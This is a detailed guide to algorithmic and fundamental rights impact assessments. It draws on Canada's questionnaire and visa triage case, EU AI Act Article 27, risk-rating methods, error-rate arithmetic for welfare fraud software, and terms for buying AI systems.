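For other questions, an assessor can complete the form twice, once with the lowest plausible answers and once with the highest. The agency would then report a range from 83 to 95, list the unanswered questions that produced the range, and plan for Level III until it had answers. An earlier version of the Government of Canada's online form, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, had about 80 questions, took at least 35 minutes and could be used any number of times.

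### The visa triage assessment

In January 2022 the immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), published its assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* explains that it began using such models in 2018 for applications from China and India, and added a third model for all other countries in January 2022. The models automatically approve the eligibility part of straightforward applications. Some of these applications come from people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The system assigns the remaining applications to officers by complexity. Officers still check every applicant's admissibility, meaning whether there are grounds to keep the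 person out, and make the final decision. According to IRCC (2022), the system never refuses an application or recommends refusing one.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared this assessment with what applicants wrote online. The assessment gave the system Level II and rated its impact on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". The reasons given were that the system only sorts applications and approves eligibility, and that it follows immigration law. The assessment also stated that officers would not know the sorting rules or receive the system's analysis, so the software could not influence them.

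IRCC's 2023 assessment of a similar system for work permits shows how such reasoning affects a score. The department answered that the stakes of the decisions were very high, which added four points. It then chose "little to no impact" for rights, for dignity and privacy, for health, for economic interests and for the environment. Those five answers added one point each to a raw score of 52, while the questions about data added 22.

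These ratings depend on which decision one considers. The form asks about the impact of "the decision", and refusing someone a work permit affects that person's income. IRCC answered for the part it had automated, which could only find applicants eligible. Its reading is understandable, because officers would make the refusals with or without the software, but it leaves out what happens to the applications that the software does not approve. If officers deal with easy cases sooner, difficult ones may wait longer, or they may move faster because officers have more time. IRCC expected them to move faster, and its rating of "little to no impact" depends on that.

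### Peer review and short answers

The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visa model. Das and colleagues describe the model as a decision tree, which sorts applications through a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow. The reviewers praised its transparency and documentation and supported retraining it every three months. They also suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks, but IRCC kept the decision trees because they are easier to explain.

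The review mainly covered how IRCC built and tested the model, with little on how officers decide. According to the catalogue entry for IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the review dates from 2018 and does not cover all the considerations in the directive, which came later. The review also could not have tested the third model, which serves applicants from most of the world, as IRCC launched it in 2022. A reader who saw only that the system had passed peer review would get too favourable an impression.

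Das and colleagues criticise the questionnaire for relying on closed answers. By their count, only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long explanation, which leaves little room to describe how the system works or whom it affects. Their count is probably based on a later form than the one IRCC completed for its 2022 release, because a 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* still had 51 risk questions. The form revised in 2025 has more than twenty prompts for written explanation in its impact section alone, although many appear only after a particular answer.

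In the work permit case, IRCC had room to explain its ratings for health, economic interests and the environment, but it wrote nearly the same sentence each time, saying that the tools would only sort applications and approve some of them. More space alone would not have been enough. The written explanations also carry no points, so an assessor could describe a serious harm in detail, select "little to no impact" above it, and add only one point to the score.

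### What applicants wrote on Reddit

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts in September 2025 from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. They used software to group the posts by subject into 42 clusters, then read the three specifically about visitor visas. One was about refusals and how to strengthen an application, another about delays, and the third about when and how to apply.

The applicants were trying to work out rules that nobody had told them. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay, but the refusal letter cited insufficient finances. Others asked how much money to show, whether a US visa would speed things up, or whether a family should apply together. Das and colleagues conclude that the documentation helps officials and reviewers understand the model but doesn't help the people whose applications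 the model sorts.

Applicants repeatedly raised the subject of waiting. One reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390. Another was pregnant and wanted her parents with her when she gave birth in November. They had already been refused once, and she feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later. The assessment treated effects as moderate and reversible, but if her parents' visas came after the birth, approval could not undo their absence. The study's most useful lesson for an assessor is that delay can do permanent harm even if the applicant eventually succeeds.

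The study does not show that the triage system caused any of these problems. Applicants usually cannot tell how software handled their files, and the refusal letters came from officers. The visitor visa clusters made up only about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. People who were refused or waited a long time may also be more likely to post than people whose visas arrived on time, and Reddit no longer had deleted posts or those of banned users. Das and colleagues treat the discussions as individual accounts and do not claim that they represent public opinion. To measure the system's effect, a researcher would need processing times and refusal rates by nationality for comparable applications with and without triage.

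New Canadian Media put the study's findings to IRCC for its article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The department replied that its tools do not make or alter decisions, that officers treat applicants consistently whatever their country, and that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, said that applicants have no formal way to challenge their triage classification, and that the records they can obtain contain no plain statement of whether triage played a part. Both accounts can be true, because an applicant may be able to contest a refusal but not the triage classification.

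Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, another immigration lawyer, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argued that officers who see a file marked as risky tend to look for reasons to refuse it. IRCC says officers do not receive the visa system's analysis. They do see the work permit system's triage result in a spreadsheet, and IRCC relies on training and neutral presentation to stop it from influencing them. An independent test of whether these measures work would be more informative than another question on the form.

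### What scores are good for

A questionnaire makes different teams consider the same matters. Without one, the welfare agency might write at length about accuracy and forget to ask whether a suspension can be reversed. The fixed points also make it harder for an official to call a favoured project low-risk, since a critic can check the published answers and find the doubtful one. The contradiction between "very high" stakes and "little to no impact" is easy to find in IRCC's assessment because the form shows both answers with their points.

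The form is also quick enough that a department with dozens of systems can complete it in an hour or two for each and use the results to decide where to spend months of work. But that time covers only answering the questions. Finding out whether the software treats disabled claimants fairly takes much longer, and a "yes" gets the same score whether the department has checked carefully or only hopes it is true.

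Published scores let outsiders compare systems. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a workload model for employment insurance a raw score of 30 and Level I, while IRCC's work permit system has a score of 52 and Level II. Readers can trace the difference to particular answers. William Tao, an immigration lawyer who has criticised the assessments, still relies on them as his main public source about the systems that affect his clients, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

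Comparisons become less reliable when the form changes. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the Secretariat has repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, and regards the tool as a work in progress. A score of 52 from 2023 therefore does not mean the same as a score of 52 from 2026. Levels are easier to compare than scores, but they hide differences within each level. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists both visitor visa triage and a system for spouses living in Canada at Level II, though a mistake in a spousal case could matter far more than one in a visitor visa case.

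The precision of the scores is also misleading. A score of 56.2% is a sum of points that officials assigned to unlike things, not a measurement. In the work permit assessment, the system received four points for very high stakes and another four because one part of the department had built it and another part used it. No experiment could show that these are equally dangerous. The points reflect a policy judgement, which may be sensible, but a different reasonable judgement could put the same system at another level.

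A department that wants a lower level can easily look for one, because it answers the questions itself, can see the points in advance, and can repeat the online form until the result suits it. This does not prove that departments manipulate their scores, and an honest team would also repeat the form to test uncertain answers. Under the wording proposed in 2024, peer reviewers would examine the assessment as well as the system, which would help from Level II upwards. Level I systems get no peer review, so a department that understated its risks enough to reach Level I would also avoid the expert most likely to notice. Reviewers could usefully check at least a sample of the Level I systems that score just below the boundary.

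The revised form covers some of the missing context with questions about which clients will suffer the most significant negative effects, how badly someone could be hurt if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, and whether people could be worse off because the system was not applied to them. The last question applies to the visa applicants whom the software does not approve automatically. An assessor could use it to report how long they wait and how the wait harms them, even though delay has no category of its own.

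The level sets minimum safeguards, and a department can do more. If the welfare agency reached Level II by a single mitigation point, it could still have an investigator make every decision to suspend a payment. It could record that it did so because the score was close to the boundary and some claimants have no savings.

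## Assessing effects on people's rights

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a written account of whom a system could harm, which of their rights it would affect, how badly, and what the organisation will do about it, whereas Canada's questionnaire produces a score and a level. The rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a short course by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), explains that the AI Act uses "fundamental" instead of "human" in the name only because that is the EU's usual word. The idea of a FRIA comes from the human rights assessments that companies were already making of their own projects.

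### What the assessment must contain

RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a page on a compliance-training site, reproduces Article 27 of the AI Act as amended in 2026. A deployer must set out six things before it first uses the system:

1. the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose
2. how long and how often it will use the system
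3. the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect in that setting
4. the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the supplier's information
5. how human oversight will work, following the supplier's instructions
6. what it will do if the harm happens, including internal governance and complaints

Article 27's short list omits things that most readers would expect: ratings of likelihood or severity, alternatives to the system, and the option of not using it. The sixth item covers measures "in the case of the materialisation of those risks". Read literally, that means what the welfare agency does after an honest claimant has lost her money, so a good complaints desk might satisfy it. Only human oversight and the supplier's own duties address prevention. An agency could comply with the law by writing down only the six items, without considering whether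 to drop the software.

Guides to the FRIA fill these gaps. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, divides the work into five phases. In the first, planning and scoping, the deployer decides which system and use to assess, who will do the work, whom to consult and what resources are needed. In the second, the team develops scenarios of harm, judges how severe and likely each one is, and chooses mitigations. In the third, the deployer weighs the remaining risks, decides whether to deploy the system and publishes a summary. The fourth is monitoring and review once the system is running. The fifth, consultation with affected people, runs through the other four.

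Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute, quoted by ECNL, looks for a team that has human rights expertise and a mandate to advise against deployment. The mandate is easy to overlook. If the agency's managers tell the team to "complete the FRIA so that we can launch in May", they have decided to deploy the system before the team can advise against it.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 lists seven items for impact assessments of high-impact AI: the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and the model's capability, the potential impacts, a schedule for reassessment, an analysis of costs, the results of independent review, and acceptance of the risk. The two lists only partly overlap.

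| Content | EU Article 27 | US M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes, with the process around the system | Yes, with the expected benefit |
| Length and frequency of use | Yes | No separate item |
| Affected groups | Yes | Only as part of potential impacts |
| Harms | Yes, for each group | Yes, as potential impacts |
| Quality of data and model | No separate item | Yes |
| Human oversight and complaints | Yes | Separate duties outside the assessment |
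| Costs | No | Yes |
| Independent review | No | Yes |
| Acceptance of risk | No | Yes |
| Reassessment | Separate duty to update | Yes, with a schedule |

The European list gives a better picture of the people affected, but the American list gives decision-makers more information because it includes benefits and costs. Nobody can tell whether a harm is justified without knowing what the system achieves. Suppose the welfare agency's manual checks recover €4 million a year, and the supplier promises that the software will recover €5 million and cost €800,000. A careless assessor would list a benefit of €5 million. The real gain over the manual checks is €200,000, which is little to weigh against hundreds of wrongful suspensions. European assessments would be better if they also covered benefits and costs, provided that they listed the benefits in a separate column from the harms.

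### From the process to the rights

The assessor begins by tracing what happens to one claim after the software scores it. If an investigator suspends payment, the claimant gets a letter and has a set number of days to reply, then someone reads the reply and decides whether to resume payment. Many of the harms will come from these later steps, which the supplier's documents hardly cover. The assessment should state the software's purpose just as specifically. A reviewer can test a purpose such as "finding overpayments above €500", but "improving programme integrity" could justify almost anything.

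A claimant's risk of wrongful suspension depends heavily on how often the agency runs the software. Suppose that one round of scoring leads to wrongful suspensions for 500 of the 100,000 claimants, or 0.5%. If the agency ran the score every month and errors were independent from month to month, a claimant's chance of being wrongly suspended at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.995¹², or about 5.8%. In practice, errors are not independent, because someone whose irregular wages look suspicious in March will probably look suspicious in April too. Fewer people would therefore be wrongly suspended, but some of them would lose their money repeatedly.

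The next step is to identify the affected groups. A suspension affects claimants and also their children, who do not appear in the fraud scores. In welfare cases, ECNL points to migrants whose documents do not match, who live in informal housing or who struggle with the language of official letters. Any of these circumstances can make an honest person look dishonest, or stop her from clearing her name in time. Groups also overlap. The software might treat both disabled claimants and recent migrants tolerably well on average, but flag a large share of disabled recent migrants. An assessor who checked only one characteristic at a time would miss this.

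In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) focus on such overlaps and on people's vulnerability. They count 23 rights that the AI Act identifies and argue that AI can affect others. The Charter is therefore a safer checklist, and its first fifty articles set out the rights. Most will not apply to benefits software, and assessors can dismiss those that clearly don't, such as the right to marry, in a few words.

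It helps to describe the event before naming the right, because an entry such as "Non-discrimination: possible impact" doesn't help anyone make a decision. Suppose a cleaner with irregular shifts gets a high score, cannot understand the letter, misses the deadline and goes six weeks without money. Her right to social assistance is clearly at stake. So is her right to an effective remedy, because she had no real chance to answer, and perhaps her right not to suffer discrimination. The assessor should rate each right that the event affects.

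### Rating likelihood and severity

Severity depends on how seriously the harm affects each person, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. Likelihood is the chance that the harm will occur. It is hard to combine these factors without overlooking any of them.

The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero has developed one of the better-known methods. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents it to researchers applying for EU funding. The European Commission published this note, but it is not official EU guidance. The assessment starts with planning, scoping and identifying risks, then moves to analysing and managing them. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights.

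Mantelero's approach bases each rating on likelihood and severity. Likelihood combines probability with exposure, the share of the affected population that the harm could reach. Severity combines gravity with effort, meaning how hard it would be for the victims to overcome the harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that users of a free desktop program from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, also rate four risk indicators for each affected right.

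The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights treat the number of victims, or exposure, as part of severity, whereas Mantelero puts it under likelihood. Either choice is defensible, but an assessor who counts exposure under both will exaggerate widespread harms and understate grave harms to a few people.

The ratings also depend on which group the assessor uses to calculate the risk. Suppose that ten of the 500 wrongly suspended claimants lose their homes. That is one in 10,000 of all claimants, but one in 50 of those wrongly suspended. If all ten came from a group of 40 private tenants with no savings, it is one in four of that group. All three figures are correct, and an agency that wanted a low rating would choose the first. Article 27 ties the risks to categories of people, which is a good reason to report the last figure as well.

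The table below shows the ratings for five harms from one round of scoring. For this example only, likelihood is low if the harm affects less than 0.1% of the relevant group, medium up to 1%, high up to 10% and very high above that. The relevant group is all 100,000 claimants, except in the discrimination row, where it is the disabled claimants.

| Harm | Main right affected | Likelihood | Severity | Product, scoring each level 1 to 4 |
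|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claimant fills in another form about spending | Private life | Very high | Low | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Investigators read the bank records of 3,000 people whom they then clear | Data protection | High | Medium | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 500 honest claimants go six weeks without money | Social assistance | Medium | High | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| The software wrongly flags 6.5% of disabled claimants and 3.2% of others | Non-discrimination | High | High | 3 × 3 = 9 |
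| Ten wrongly suspended claimants lose their homes | Private and family life | Low | Very high | 1 × 4 = 4 |

### Why multiplying and averaging mislead

In the last column, the ten lost homes and the tedious form both score 4 out of 16, and many risk registers would show both in green. They are not equally bad, so there is a flaw in the way the scores are calculated.

The mistake is to treat ranks as quantities. The numbers 1 to 4 order the levels but do not measure the distance between them. Losing a home is not four times as bad as filling in a form. Suppose the agency scored the same four levels of severity as 1, 2, 5 and 20. Their order and the judgements behind them would not change, but the products in the table would become 4, 6, 10, 15 and 20, and the lost homes would move from joint last to first. Because the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers, the agency should not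 use the products to decide what to work on.

Multiplying probability by size gives the expected loss when an assessor knows the real value of both, and this is a good way to compare two machines that break down. The numbers in the table are only labels, though, and there is no agreed unit for losing a home. Even a correct expected value would leave out who bears the loss, so ten minutes of irritation for everyone could come to the same total as a catastrophe for ten families. Scores can help an office with a hundred risks decide where to start, but they still have these problems.

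A simple alternative is to begin with severity and move the rating down one level if likelihood is low. The form is then rated low, the bank records medium, and the other three harms high. The agency can use likelihood to decide which of those three to deal with first. Like the points in Canada's questionnaire, this rule is a judgement, and another agency might reasonably want likelihood to count for more. But it prevents a rare disaster from falling to the bottom of the list. Similarly, under the Guiding Principles, an organisation that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible.

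Averaging the products makes things worse, because adding another harm to the list can make the software look safer. The mean of the five products is 5.8. If the agency added a sixth row for a slightly annoying letter to every claimant, with a product of 4, the mean would fall to 5.5.

The same objection applies to offsetting a harm to one right with a gain in another. Suppose the software also speeds up payment for 80,000 people, which helps them enjoy their right to social assistance. An agency might weigh this benefit against the discrimination against disabled claimants and report a small overall gain. But faster payments to others do not help the disabled claimant whose payment stopped. Rights belong to individuals, and one of their purposes is to protect people whom the majority would find it convenient to sacrifice.

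Courts often weigh conflicting rights, but only after the harm has been established. Under the Charter, a limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The agency's benefits may help justify a harm under this test, but they do not make it smaller, so the assessment should keep the harm's rating and record the justification beside it. The exception is a gain that repairs the same harm to the same person. For example, if a claimant's payments were wrongly suspended and the agency pays her the arrears with interest and covers her bank charges, it can fairly lower the severity.

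### Mitigations and what remains

Each serious harm needs a measure that specifically addresses it. ECNL lists staff training on its own and reliance on the supplier's assurances as weak mitigations. A stronger entry in the assessment states the measure, the person responsible, the date and the evidence that will show whether it worked.

For the benefits software, the agency could require an investigator to speak to the claimant before suspending a benefit. It could also keep paying the part that covers rent during a suspension, and limit suspensions to ten days unless a manager renews them. Speaking to the claimant makes wrongful suspensions rarer. The other two measures make them less harmful, which matters because the agency will never find every mistake in advance. Better letters might also help, but probably not a claimant who has already missed the deadline.

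Some mitigations threaten another right. The agency needs to know which claimants are disabled to find out whether the software flags them too often, but EU law gives health data special protection. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added to the Act in the Digital Omnibus, lets deployers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only exceptionally, where it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also restrict access to the data, withhold it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

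*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, objects that using sensitive data to check for discrimination makes the use of such data in AI more normal, and that replacing names with codes is weak protection. The objection is reasonable, but an agency that refuses to look at data on disability will not find out whether it discriminates against disabled people. It is sensible to list the check as both a mitigation for discrimination and a new risk to data protection, and to rate it as both.

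The assessor then rates the harms again and describes the residual risk clearly enough that the person who accepts it could not misunderstand it. For example, the assessor might write, "We expect about 150 honest claimants in each round to go without money to live on for up to ten days. We think claimants are now very unlikely to lose their homes, but we have no data on tenants who were already in arrears." This is much more useful than "residual risk: medium", and someone can check the forecast a year later. Until then, the assessment should say that the fall from 500 wrongful suspensions to 150 is only a hope.

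### Using a DPIA for part of the work

The agency will probably also need a DPIA for the same software, which could mean describing it twice. The original AI Act required the FRIA to "complement" the DPIA but didn't specify how. The European Parliament and Council adopted new wording in July 2026. If a deployer has already met an Article 27 obligation through a DPIA, it may now refer to the relevant sections of that DPIA in its FRIA or copy them in.

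On a favourable reading, this change removes duplication. ECNL is critical of the Digital Omnibus as a whole, but it accepts this change in *AI Omnibus* (2026) and points out that its own guide had recommended cross-references. It had feared that DPIAs would replace FRIAs altogether, and it welcomed the continued requirement for deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system.

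EDRi has no objection to relying on a DPIA where it really covers the point, but fears that deployers will declare that it covers everything, add a reference and skip the rest. In principle a good DPIA considers all fundamental rights, but EDRi argues, without giving figures, that the vast majority of organisations concentrate on data security. It also argues that a study of personal data can easily miss harms that come from automation itself, from the design of a system or from data that is not personal.

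ECNL also signed EDRi's paper, so the two readings are not as far apart as they look. They differ over what deployers will do with the text more than over what it permits. The wording itself favours the narrow use. A deployer may refer to the DPIA only for an obligation that the DPIA already meets, so it has to check the six items one at a time. For the benefits software, that check might look like this:

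| Article 27 item | What the DPIA probably covers | What the FRIA must add |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The data that the agency collects, and why | What investigators do with a score |
| Length and frequency | How long the agency keeps the data | How often it scores each claimant |
| Affected people | Claimants whose records it uses | Their children, and groups at particular risk |
| Risks of harm | Leaks, intrusive checks, perhaps bias | Hunger, debt, eviction, fear of claiming |
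| Human oversight | Safeguards for automated decisions | Whether investigators have time to disagree with the score |
| Response and complaints | Requests to see or correct data | Getting a suspension lifted quickly |

The DPIA provides only part of what each row needs. Another agency's DPIA might provide more, especially if that agency took the words "rights and freedoms" in data protection law seriously. It is usually better to copy the relevant passage into the FRIA than to refer to it, because readers without access to an unpublished DPIA cannot check whether the reference is sound.

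Another solution is to write one document with two parts. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, from a Catalan data protection site, starts with a single description of the project, the AI system and the organisations involved. It then has separate tests for whether the project needs a DPIA and whether it needs a FRIA, followed by the data protection analysis. This avoids most of the duplication, and an empty FRIA part would be hard to overlook. However, the template's length might discourage a small council.

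### The official template

Article 27 requires the AI Office, the European Commission's body for the AI Act, to develop a template for a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. Deployers will have to send the completed template to the national authority that supervises the market, unless an exemption applies. The AI Office appears not to have issued a final version by early December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announces a consultation on a draft, and *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines with a template among the guidance planned for 2026. The duty does not start until December 2027, so the delay has not yet prevented anyone from complying.

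The template is meant to let deployers comply "in a simplified manner", which worries people who want the assessments to be thorough. ECNL warns that the temptation to reduce the FRIA to a checklist is strong. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, wants fuller guidance to accompany the template. But a questionnaire gives small councils somewhere to start, and authorities will find it easier to compare answers that come in the same order. How thorough the assessments are will depend largely on whether the final form has room for scenarios and reasons, or mainly boxes to tick.

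An agency can begin before the final form appears, because the law already fixes the six things an assessment must contain. Filling in the form is the easier part of the work, and an assessor who has already written up those six things properly, with ratings, mitigations and residual risk, should be able to do it in a few days.

### Language models as drafting aids

A language model can now draft a plausible description of the process, the groups affected and their rights in minutes, and even a table of ratings. This is useful for a small team that might otherwise forget the claimants' children or the right to a remedy. But the draft will look finished even if it misses the most serious harm. It will contain the harms that people commonly write about, while the worst problem in this agency may be that it sends letters on Fridays and its helpline is closed until Tuesday.

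It is better for the team to draw up a list of harms from interviews and complaint files before asking the model what they have left out. If team members read the model's list first, they may spend their time editing it and never write their own. The agency can also easily compare the two lists to see which harms it would have missed without the interviews. Suppose that claimants described 20 harms and the model, working only from the description of the system, proposed 14 of them. If even one of the six missing harms was an eviction, that omission would matter more than the model's 70% success rate.

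The team should treat a model's ratings of harms with more caution than its lists of harms. A model that has only the supplier's brochure cannot work out how many tenants have no savings, so its rating of "medium" is a guess, even if it looks like a finding. The agency should also keep claimants' files out of any service it has not cleared for personal data. The assessment can record who checked each harm the model proposed and against what evidence, and the team should delete any mitigation that nobody in the agency has agreed to carry out.

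## Testing the system and getting information from its supplier

The welfare agency needs figures before it can rate a harm as likely or unlikely, and it will have to collect most of them itself. It has to find out whether the data behind the software suit the job, how accurate the software is on the agency's own claims, and whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. It also has to find out what investigators do with the scores and whether the new arrangement works better than the current manual checks.

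### What an error rate means

Suppose the agency runs the software on 10,000 past claims. In 500 of them the claimant was not entitled to the money. At the cut-off that the supplier recommends, the results look like this:

| | Wrongful claims | Correct claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A supplier could truthfully report that the software catches 80% of wrongful claims, that it wrongly flags only 10% of correct ones, or that it classifies 89.5% of all claims correctly. But 950 of the 1,350 people it flags, or 70%, did nothing wrong. An investigator about to suspend a payment needs that 70% figure most. The 89.5% figure is close to useless, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right 95% of the time.

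The share of flagged people who are honest is high because wrongful claims are rare. The software flags 10% of honest claimants and 80% of wrongful ones, but the honest group is so much larger that it accounts for more of the people flagged. The share therefore changes from place to place even if the software behaves in the same way. If the supplier had tested it on 5,000 wrongful and 5,000 correct claims, only 11% of the flagged claimants would have been honest. In a district where 1% of claims are wrongful, 93% would be. An agency that relies on results from another city needs to know how common wrongful claims were there.

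The agency plans to investigate only the claims with the top 5% of scores, or 500 of these 10,000, so it should repeat the test at that cut-off. A stricter cut-off usually spares some honest claimants an investigation but misses more wrongful claims.

### Errors by group

The 10% error rate is an average across two groups with very different rates. Suppose 7,600 of the correct claims come from group A and 1,900 from group B. The software wrongly flags 608 people in group A, or 8%, and 342 in group B, or 18%. An honest person in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. The average stays near group A's rate only because group A is four times as large.

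With 1,900 people in the smaller group, chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. If the group had only 50 people, a measured rate of 18% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 31%. The agency would then have to collect more cases or report the range, and could not fairly conclude that there was no difference.

### Whether the data suit the job

All of these figures are reliable only if the agency's records show which claims were wrongful, rather than whom investigators suspected in the past. A better but expensive test is to have investigators thoroughly check a random sample of claims, without suspending anyone. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to measure how often the software flags honest people, but it would contain only about 50 wrongful claims, too few to give more than a rough estimate of how much fraud the software catches.

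In the United States, Vought's memorandum requires an impact assessment to summarise the data used to design, train, test and run a system. The summary must explain how the data were collected and prepared, and whether they suit the system's purpose. Where relevant, it must also describe what information the data contain about groups protected by discrimination law.

Public bodies in Europe can ask for similar information through the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a set of voluntary terms to attach to a contract. The clauses require the supplier to examine its assumptions about what the data measure. This could be the most revealing requirement for the benefits software, because "fraud" in another city's records might mean a court conviction or a failure to answer a letter.

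### Investigators and manual checks

The 950 wrongly flagged claimants lose money only if an investigator suspends their payments. If investigators clear 80% of them, 190 people lose their income for a while. If investigators trust the score and clear only 20%, 760 do. The software is identical in both cases, so a test of its output alone would miss this fourfold difference in harm.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The European Commission's clauses require suppliers to help staff remain aware of it, and Vought requires periodic training specific to the system. Neither measure would show the agency how its own investigators behave. The agency could find out by giving the same closed files to two groups of investigators, one with the scores and one without. If the files included claims that were correct but had high scores, it could compare how many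 of them each group cleared. No claimant would lose money, because the files are already closed.

Vought also requires agencies to compare the expected benefit with existing processes. Suppose that staff manually check the same 10,000 claims and flag 600, of which 240 are wrongful and 360 are correct. Sixty per cent of the people they flag are honest, which is only slightly better than the software's 70%. The totals differ much more, because the software would catch 160 more wrongful claims than the staff do but flag 590 more honest people, or nearly four for each extra wrongful claim. Someone has to decide whether catching those extra claims justifies flagging that many more honest people, and this choice would not be clear from the percentages alone. The agency should also measure the manual checks by group, since its staff may treat group B no better than the software does.

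### Testing without the code

An agency that buys software often cannot see the code, model or training data. Under Vought's memorandum, the agency must test the system anyway. It can query the service and observe the output, or give the supplier evaluation data and obtain the results.

The agency can query the service by submitting claims and recording the scores. It can submit the same claim twice to see whether the score is stable, or submit pairs of claims that differ in one detail, such as the number of employers, to see how far the score moves. Invented claims work for these tests and raise no privacy problem, but they cannot be used to measure an error rate, because an invented claimant is neither honest nor dishonest. Paired claims can also miss indirect discrimination. Changing the disability entry might have no effect while the software penalises gaps in employment, which are more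 common among disabled people. The agency therefore needs to test real claims too.

The other method suits a supplier that will not allow thousands of queries. The agency sends the supplier a file of real claims, with data protection terms in place, but withholds the outcomes so that the supplier cannot adjust the software to fit them. The supplier returns the scores, and the agency works out the errors.

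The Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) companion memorandum on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is stricter. The data for an independent evaluation should be as close as possible to the data in real use, and the supplier should have no access to the evaluation data. This is hard to reconcile with giving the supplier evaluation data. A sensible compromise is to divide the claims into two sets, send one to the supplier, and keep the other to test the finished system. If the system does much better on the first set, the supplier may have tuned it to those claims. OMB still lets suppliers do the testing themselves, provided the agency watches closely and, if practicable, gets results detailed enough to reproduce.

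Both methods show what the software does but not why it does it. The results also apply only to the version and task the agency tested, which is a particular problem with general-purpose models, whose uses are not fixed.

### What suppliers volunteer

Some American governments ask suppliers to describe their own systems. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, has a form for this, the AI FactSheet, with 23 open questions on topics such as design, data, performance and intended use. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 on a published transparency scale.

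Suppliers did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Another sheet listed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer could conclude little from that figure, because the benefits software is about as accurate and most of the people it flags are honest.

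The suppliers had understandable reasons. The coalition publishes the sheets in a searchable registry, where customers may first come across a product, so suppliers wrote them partly as advertisements. They also worried that public records laws might force a government to release whatever they told it, and that competitors could then read it. One said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on a model from another company that had not told them what it had used for training, so a longer form would not have helped them to answer.

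Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the sheets are still useful for starting a conversation. For example, one supplier wrote that it manages bias through mandatory human review. A buyer can ask who the reviewers are, how long they spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. One official recalled a supplier that gave honest but imperfect answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it. The researchers advise governments to follow up on the sheets and combine them with audits, pilots and tests. They also advise the coalition not to certify a product's quality from its sheet alone.

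The study's evidence of poor disclosure is stronger than its evidence for dialogue. Anyone with access to the sheets can check whether they contain performance results, while the evidence that dialogue helps relies on what participants remembered. The study did not measure whether agencies that asked more questions learned more or bought better systems. The researchers also worked with the coalition's leaders and interviewed people who had already chosen to take part in its work, and suppliers who don't take part may well disclose less.

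### Terms to put in the contract

The welfare agency can most easily insist on answers before it signs the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. The two official documents on buying AI contain most of the terms it needs.

| Term | What the agency secures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trial before delivery | A test in the agency's own environment, on request, against measures and thresholds set beforehand | European Commission |
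| Independent evaluation | Access and time to run its own tests | OMB |
| Test methods | An account of how the supplier tests, which staff may share within the agency | OMB |
| Documentation | The origin and preparation of the data, accuracy for particular groups, and known limits | European Commission |
| Logs | Automatic records of what the system did, with real-time access as an option | European Commission |
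| Help with the FRIA | Cooperation on request, as an option | European Commission |
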